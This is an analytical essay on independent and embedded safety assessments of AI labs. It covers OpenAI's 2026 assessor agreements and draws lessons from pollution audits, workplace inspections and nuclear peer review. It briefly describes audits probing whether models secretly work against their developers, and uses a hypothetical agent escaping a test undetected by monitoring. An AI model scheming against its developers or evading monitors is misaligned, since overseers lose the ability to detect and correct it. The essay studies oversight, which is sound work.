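Three days after the letter, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. It proposed that labs start with the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the limits on what those agents can access, and whether models pursue the goals people intend. These are good priorities after the Hugging Face attack, but an assessor could report on all three without learning what happens to an engineer who asks for a delay.

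### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models) and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

That clause committed Google, Meta and xAI to some form of outside assessment, which is more than their safety frameworks had done. But it requires much less of a lab than Altman's promise did, because an assessor could spend two weeks on a few documents and still count as an independent evaluator of safety practices.

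The difference mattered in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its new agreements with assessors supported its commitments under the accord. Zvi noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's earlier pledge and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements on 16 November. The table compares them with the summer investigation and Anthropic's arrangement.

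| Assessor | Access | Contact with staff | Funding | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, at OpenAI | Records of the Hugging Face agents, over six days on site | A technical contact at OpenAI | METR takes no payment from labs | Published a report |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | "Employee-like" | Can speak with staff | Anthropic pays | Standards not settled |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Approved list; OpenAI must know before talks with anyone else | Unclear | Two reports, after redactions |
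| METR, at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from one large training run | Unclear | METR takes no payment from labs | After redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and records, for six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Will publish some findings |

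Apollo's team of six has the most ambitious task, which is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will check four claims by OpenAI: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. A claim that Apollo can prove wrong is much more useful than a general request to look around, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach.

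METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR will also assess the systems that monitor models if it and OpenAI can agree on the scope.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which might suggest some independence.

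Transluce has been the most open about its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what they requested and what OpenAI refused. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, but the full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

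That last arrangement matters because internal models may be the most dangerous ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on an internal one, the public would read only about the released models. The board's committee would know about the failure, but it would have to decide by itself whether to act.

Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had all signed the evaluators' letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms that met some of the letter's conditions, such as editorial control and a route to the board, but fell well short on access and publication. Transluce may have judged that limited access was better than none. Its acceptance also shows how little bargaining power even well-known assessors have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost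 dictate terms to them".

### Where the agreements fall short

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the four agreements for their narrow scope. According to NPR, she said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She argued that conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

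The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October were harsher. Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said that in his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much more, and nobody had a good answer. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their point that the auditors do not have employee-like access.

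OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's reply is partly fair. The assurance levels and the evaluators' letter are proposals by interested parties, not agreed standards. Brundage and colleagues reserve continuous access to internal messages for level 3, so a lab that withheld its Slack messages could still pass a level 2 audit. But OpenAI also offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier, and a lack of standards doesn't explain that.

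The rules for using what employees say may be a bigger obstacle than the approved list. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a reasonable protection against gossip and mistakes when the claim is technical. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager asked her to leave a bad result out of a report. If no record exists, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the embarrassing fact before publishing it. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but even asking for confirmation might help the company guess who had spoken.

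Apollo can also report how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These protections are valuable for a report on how models behave, but they help less with one on culture, where employees' accounts are often the main evidence.

The agreements give assessors access to training records and unreleased models, which meets parts of assurance level 2, but they give much less access to the organisation itself. At level 2, auditors would also read release checklists and decision records and interview people in safety, security, policy and product. The four assessments are mostly outside evaluations done with inside access, and Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

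Some critics still welcomed the collaborations. Nathan Calvin, who thought METR's scope was extremely narrow, called them reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should show whether OpenAI is doing so. Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release models, where safety culture matters most. If OpenAI delays or narrows the assessment, the critics will have a stronger case.

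AI companies have already moved faster than the assessors. Transluce was due to start in early December, and a four-month assessment would run until mid-March if it began on the day of the announcement. By 4 December OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. The same newsletter reports that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, which proposed legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. OpenAI had also released figures on how well its basic models predict text over time, as a possible measure of the industry's progress. Such figures help outsiders follow how fast models improve, but they don't show how managers respond to a warning.

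### Google, Meta and xAI

The evaluators' letter cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI as calls for embedded assessment. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta then signed the accord, but none of them appears to have announced an embedded assessor by early December 2026.

Some companies have been more open with their model weights. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had published the weights of its most capable model, while Google and xAI had published those of less capable ones. Anyone with enough computers can test such a model for as long as they like, without the company's permission or supervision. In that narrow sense, an outsider could examine Meta's model more freely than SecureBio could examine Astra. But the weights don't show how a company decided to release a model, including who wanted to delay the launch.

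All three labs may also use outside testers without embedding them. Meta has at least some experience of this, since ITPro linked an incident there to mistakes by Irregular, a testing contractor that OpenAI and Anthropic also used. Kumari reported in November that much of the industry's testing remained in-house (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Google DeepMind, for example, combines automated tests with specialist teams that try to get round a model's safeguards.

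### Who the assessors are, and who pays them

The field of outside assessment consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. That is a small pool in which to find people who understand the most advanced models and have no ties to the companies that build them.

METR's disclosures show how hard it is for an assessor to stay independent. It takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but it gets access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products, which it admits encourages "a cordial relationship". It works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab employees, and some people on the project covered by the disclosures had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

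METR deserves credit for saying so, and its new conflict-of-interest policy is meant to balance potential bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met through work. But assessors from the same community as a lab's safety staff may share their assumptions. Including some people from aviation or nuclear safety would help, because they have investigated organisations before, though they may know less about models.

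A nonprofit that refuses a lab's money still depends on the lab for access. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee that it could threaten to withhold, but it can decide not to go ahead with the second assessment. Only a right of access that the lab can't withdraw would remove that pressure.

Labs can easily afford deeper audits. A level 2 audit might cost $1 million, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes at the revenue rate it reported in August. Finding people is harder. Apollo's six staff will spend four months on one group of questions, or two person-years. Covering four such groups at each of the five main labs every year would take about 40 people working full-time. A few dozen organisations could perhaps supply them, but many of their staff already have other work, and some would have to turn down job offers from the labs they were assessing.

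## Do outside audits make organisations safer?

Recruiting those assessors is worthwhile only if audits change what companies do. Embedded assessment at AI labs is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on safety. The strongest evidence comes from factories in India and workplaces in California, where researchers compared organisations that received a particular kind of scrutiny with similar ones that did not.

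### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them the audits were unreliable, despite safeguards that seemed strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

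Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then less than $500) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the readings they reported. The same test would work for an audit of an AI lab, because a fee too low to cover the work is a good reason to doubt that the work was done.

The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 with 473 plants around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed the system in four ways:

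1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

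Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

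Six months after the last audit visit, the plants with reformed audits also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The size of the average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

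The way the regulator enforced pollution limits explains why only the worst polluters responded. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants up to one and a half times over the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. An honest audit therefore put a very dirty plant in real danger of closure but had little consequence for a slightly dirty one.

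### Which of the reforms mattered?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, for example, paying auditors from a central fund would not stop the plant from looking for a lenient one. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures.

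Two comparisons give some evidence about the separate effects, but neither was randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. When the bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the old system. At plants still under the old system, auditors became more accurate after the engineers had checked their work.

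A firmer finding comes from the 15 of the 34 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year. They reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Much of the argument over AI assessors is about who they are and whom they know, but this result suggests that the terms they work under also matter a great deal.

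Under the Illinois law, the largest labs will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. The law's ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible, but Gujarat's rules also looked respectable. A well-known AI assessor may have more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with few auditors can encourage better work, but they think recent American history shows that this isn't enough without oversight.

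The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors. It is still the best available evidence that changing an audit's design can change both what auditors report and how the company behaves.

### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. If both estimates are right, the average injury cost about 18% less, which suggests that inspections prevented serious injuries more than minor ones. The improvement lasted at least five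 years.

The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed jobs, pay or sales, though the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%.

The researchers measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of firms' injury logs, because inspections do not change the incentives for recording claims. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often find a firm's log incomplete and order the firm to keep a better one. Recorded injuries may then rise although the firm has become safer. In the late 1980s, for instance, very large factories' reported injury rates more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

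Levine called a randomised trial like this one the "gold standard" of evidence, but a review by the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms Cal/OSHA had included in its draw, so they built their own comparison group from uninspected firms of the same size, industry and region. The reviewers were right that this is weaker than full randomisation, but injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

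The study is evidence for inspections by a government with legal powers. These differ greatly from an audit that a lab has agreed to, because a firm cannot choose the government's inspector or negotiate what the inspector may see. The study also measured ordinary injuries, which gave no warning of the explosion at Texas City.

Levine also warned against judging voluntary schemes by their members' records. Workplaces in one American programme have far fewer injuries than their industry's average, but their injury rates have to be below average for them to join. If 100 average firms adopt safety methods that do nothing, some will still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. If only those firms can join, the scheme will look like a success. Likewise, if labs that admit embedded assessors have fewer incidents, this may be because careful labs were more willing to admit them.

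### Peer review in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry chose a less adversarial kind of scrutiny. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they still fund. Its leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation".

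INPO's plant visits are probably the closest thing in American industry to a regular outside audit of safety culture. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to see how people run each plant, and judges the plant by standards higher than the legal minimum. In 1991 a plant could expect a visit about every 17 months. After each visit, INPO scores the plant from 1, the best, to 4, which means significant problems with how it operates. It passes useful lessons to other plants, usually without naming the source, but does not publish its evaluations. It can't fine a plant or take away its licence, so it relies on pressure from other utilities.

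Nobody can say with confidence how much safer INPO has made the plants. It inspects all of them, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison. Tighter regulation, better equipment and longer experience could also explain any improvement since 1979.

### Does secrecy buy candour?

INPO officials defended the institute's secrecy to GAO, Congress's audit office, for its report *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They said staff would be less open if their words might become public. They also expected publication to make utilities defensive and lead them to aim only for the legal requirements, because a report could make a good plant look dangerous by measuring it against a standard of excellence.

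This is plausible, and it fits what INSAG and Reason wrote about punishment and reporting. But INPO's officials offered no test of it, and an industry body has other reasons to like secrecy. A fair test would have to compare similar plants, some with public reports and some with private ones, and count the problems that staff mentioned to the visiting team.

GAO was clearer that the public lost access to some safety warnings. Over two years, the NRC chose not to issue about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, three plants had wrongly adjusted a type of relief valve, a fault that could disable a safety system. The utilities received INPO's warning, but the public could not read it. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so 12 was a small share, and much of the factual information about such events was available elsewhere. GAO still recommended that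 the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the earlier cut shows how a private audit can lead a regulator to do less. This happened more seriously when the FAA delegated safety analysis to Boeing.

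### What AI labs would lack

INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC also oversees the plants, licensing each one and keeping its own inspectors there. In 1990 the NRC began requiring those inspectors to read INPO's evaluations and make sure that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. They could not copy the evaluations or base regulatory action on them, but their access made it hard for a utility to hide a serious fault that INPO had found. AI labs have no federal regulator with comparable powers, so under a similar scheme a bad report might not reach anyone who could act on it.

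INPO also sends its evaluations to an insurer that the utilities own. Jack Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, argues that membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces this to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes each nuclear plant partly liable for an accident at any other. Anthropic has no similar liability for a disaster at OpenAI.

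AI labs share a reputation to some extent. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities supported INPO because they recognised that any one utility's actions affected all the others. A disaster at one AI lab would probably also bring stricter laws for its rivals. But a smaller failure might win those rivals some customers, whereas American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and gained little from one another's problems. Labs also have more technical secrets to protect than utilities did, so it would be difficult to use assessors from rival labs.

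The oil industry faced a similar choice after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the presidential commission on the spill might recommend a body modelled on INPO. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. Confidential peer review of AI labs should also supplement regulation, because without a regulator the public would have to trust a process it could not see.

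### Can audits reward paperwork?

In *The Audit Society*, the British accounting professor Michael Power links the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. He argues that much of this auditing reassures people more than it informs them. An auditor cannot watch everyone work, so she checks the organisation's system for controlling the work. Managers then put effort into making that system easy to check, and her approval reassures outsiders even though nobody has looked closely at the work.

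Even if nobody lies, an AI lab could have a signed form for every evaluation, complete minutes of every launch meeting and a clean audit report while its evaluations are too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

In the summer of 1984, years before damage to the reactor vessel lid was discovered at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined how well the plant's management controls worked. Equipment failures and operators' mistakes later disabled the system that supplies water to remove heat from the reactor. NRC staff told the General Accounting Office that their inspections, which concentrated on management controls, had not detected the potential for such extensive failures. The NRC had known about one design weakness since 1979 and had recommended an extra pump, but the plant had not yet installed it.

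The NRC responded by reversing the order of its inspections. Inspectors would choose one safety system and examine it from design to testing. They would look at management controls only if they found a fault, to learn why it had occurred. An auditor at an AI lab could similarly start with one evaluation, rerun it, check whether it was hard enough, and then find out who approved it and how much time they had.

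The Gujarat experiment also offers a response to Power's criticism. The old audits there were largely a ritual, and redesigning them made them much more truthful without adding paperwork. But the Gujarat auditors measured pollution, which a second person could measure again with the same equipment. Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits of things that can't be measured so directly, such as whether staff feel free to object. Better design might improve those audits too, but the experiment doesn't show this.

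Critics complained that Power had not explained how auditing keeps its influence over organisations. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, responds with a model of the audit trail, the records people leave so that someone can check their work later. He thinks the trail gradually shapes the organisation, which raises the question of what staff will choose to record.

### Will staff write more down, or less?

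An outside audit could strengthen what Reason called a reporting culture. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab notices that the monitoring software missed an agent's escape from a test. If an auditor regularly picks such incidents and asks what managers did about them, her managers will find a written report harder to ignore, so she has more reason to write one. Colleagues who see that the fault gets fixed and she is thanked may report problems too.

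She might instead expect the auditor to criticise her team, or a lawyer to obtain her message in a lawsuit. She could mention the problem by phone, or say nothing. If enough colleagues did the same, the auditor would find few problems in the records and might conclude that the lab had improved.

Counting written reports can't distinguish these cases. The California researchers solved this by using a second set of records that inspections were unlikely to distort. AI labs could use automatic computer logs in the same way, provided the people being audited could not edit them. The table shows an invented example for a lab before and after its first audit.

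| | Escapes in computer logs | Escapes staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 40 | 30 |
| Afterwards, if staff are more open | 40 | 38 |
| Afterwards, if staff are more afraid | 40 | 10 |

The number of escapes is the same in every row, but a board that saw only the staff reports would think the lab had become more dangerous in the second row and much safer in the third.

Auditors could also keep who said what confidential, as INPO does, but publish the faults they found and whether the lab corrected them. Staff would have less to fear, and the public would learn more than it does from INPO. This wouldn't fully answer INPO's officials, who worried about companies becoming defensive as well as employees being frightened. At a small lab, a published fault might also reveal which team had talked.

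### What carries over to AI labs

The table lists the main features of audits discussed here and the evidence for each.

| Feature | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, repeated checks and accuracy bonuses, combined | Randomised experiment in Gujarat | More honest reports and less pollution from the worst plants |
| Accuracy bonuses or repeated checks alone | Patterns within that experiment | Probably more honest reports |
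| Inspections by a government with legal powers | Matched comparison in California | Fewer and less costly injuries |
| Confidential visits by peers | The nuclear industry's experience | Plausible benefits, with no comparison group |
| Embedded assessors and interviews about culture | Analogy with other industries | Unknown |

Neither study tested the effect of publishing audit results, so the table leaves it out. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, and Cal/OSHA's inspectors worked for a regulator. People who expect a public report to change a lab's behaviour are relying on customers, investors or voters to apply the pressure that those regulators did.

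The Gujarat reforms would transfer best to model evaluations. A public body could collect fees from labs, assign each lab an assessor at random from an approved list, and have a second assessor repeat a random fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model. Each assignment could last several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

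Immature standards would be the main obstacle. The pollution auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Two honest assessors of an AI model might get different scores because they worded their questions differently, and there is often no agreed score at which a model is too dangerous to release. Until assessors agreed on a procedure, a bonus for accuracy would make little sense, and it might lead them to copy each other's methods to protect their pay and all miss the same danger.

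Some checks of an organisation depend less on the auditor's judgement. Two auditors with the same records should usually agree on whether a test took place before a launch, or how long a known fault stayed open. Interviews about whether managers welcome bad news could easily lead them to different conclusions, and nobody has shown that repeating such interviews makes them more accurate.

The effect of audits on rare disasters is even harder to measure. In California, injuries were common enough for researchers to detect a 9% fall. If each of five AI labs had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits halved that chance, the probability of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from about 36% to 61%. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence that the audits had worked.

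Researchers could learn faster by studying smaller events and by comparing evaluations within labs. Regulators have already randomised inspections on a large scale. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme aimed at American workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Five labs are too few for such a trial, but each runs many evaluations. An outside body could choose some evaluations at random, tell the lab in advance that it would repeat them, and then repeat a sample of the others without warning. If the lab's results were more accurate when it expected a check, that would be direct evidence that checking makes a lab more careful or more honest. Researchers would also need the launch records to find out whether managers delayed a launch when the results were bad.
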